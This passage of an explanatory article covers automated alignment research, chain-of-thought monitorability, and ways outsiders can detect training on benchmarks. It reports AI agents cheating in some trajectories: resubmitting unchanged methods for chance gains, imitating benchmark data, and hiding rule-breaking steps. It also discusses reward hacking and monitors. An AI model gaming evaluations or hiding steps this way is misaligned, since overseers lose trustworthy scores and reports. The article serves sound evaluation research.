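- Petri, a tool that tests a model's behaviour in simulated conversations, evaluated the chosen method. The researchers made no selections based on its results.

The agents optimized the geometric mean of their improvements on the guiding benchmarks, where an improvement of 1 means a method closed the whole gap to a perfect score. Improvements of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0, so the agents couldn't succeed by neglecting one benchmark. A separate rule excluded methods that significantly reduced general ability.

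For all ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard did better than the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. That comparison is fair because the leaderboard ranking didn't use the held-out scores. The top methods also did better under Petri in almost every condition. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the results didn't generalize, which suggests that the variety of tests mattered.

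Monitoring found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent trajectories, and the researchers excluded those cases. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Others built training data that imitated a benchmark, or they hid a step that broke the rules.

In another experiment on larger models, the agents used Petri scores to guide a week-long search. The scores rose, but Petri was no longer an independent test because the search had used it.

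Chen and colleagues chose failures that existing benchmarks can measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research lacks such benchmarks and that its results could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Using separate tests helps prevent overfitting to one of them but gives little protection against an error they all miss.

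### Why developers keep some signals out of the reward

A check that never affects the reward can still reveal problems that training has taught the model to hide from other checks. The reference panel's verdicts in the rubric experiment, for example, were useful partly because training had never rewarded the model for satisfying the panel.

Some developers treat a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting or answering, as a signal to protect, because rewarding particular reasoning could teach the model to write reasoning that scores well without changing what it does. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is deceptive. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning at current scales doesn't seem to reduce monitorability much.

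OpenAI discovered that model graders had accidentally scored models' chain-of-thought reasoning in some of its training. It investigated and reported evidence that this hadn't made the models harder to monitor. Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

Developers who withhold a signal give up the chance to train against the problems it reveals. The Qwen Team took a middle course by penalizing shortcuts that appeared in the model's commands, file access and network requests. This removed most of the shortcuts the monitor could recognize, but the monitor no longer provided an independent measurement.

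### What outsiders can tell about training on a test

People outside a company rarely see its training data or know which tests it used as rewards. This matters for any later score because, as NIST points out, a model may have had the chance to learn reward hacking strategies during training. Outsiders can check whether a model was exposed to a test in two main ways, but neither is conclusive.

Evaluators can compare scores on old test items with scores on new ones written after the model's training ended. Suppose a model solves 70% of 200 old tasks and 60% of 200 new ones. The standard error of the difference is about 4.7 points, so a 10-point gap is only just distinguishable from chance. Even a clear gap might mean that the new tasks are harder. Comparing it with the gap for an older model, trained before either set appeared, helps separate difficulty from exposure. A small gap doesn't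 prove that the model never trained on the old tasks, since that training may have taught skills that also work on the new ones.

The old items may also be easy for reasons unrelated to training. Gorinova and colleagues cite a study of SWE-bench in which about a third of the passing patches were for issues whose text already contained the solution. They also cite evidence consistent with models having memorised which file to edit, but a model could know where things are in a popular open-source project without having seen the benchmark.

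Benchmark creators can put a long random marker string in every file and later test whether a model can complete it. A model is extremely unlikely to produce the string by chance, so a correct completion is strong evidence that the string was in its training data. It doesn't prove that the test items were there too, because other pages may have quoted the string. Failure to complete the string is only weak evidence that the test items were absent, because the developer may have removed the string and kept the questions, or the model may have trained on the page without memorising the string.

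Neither method can reliably detect that a developer used a private test to choose a checkpoint or supply rewards, because a test can be used in these ways without its text appearing in the training data. Only the developer's records can show whether this happened. A developer that says it removed benchmark questions from its training text may still have left in reworded copies and published transcripts, or used benchmark scores during development. A more useful disclosure would list every test used to supply rewards, select training data or help choose a checkpoint, but outsiders would still need access to the records to confirm that the list was complete.
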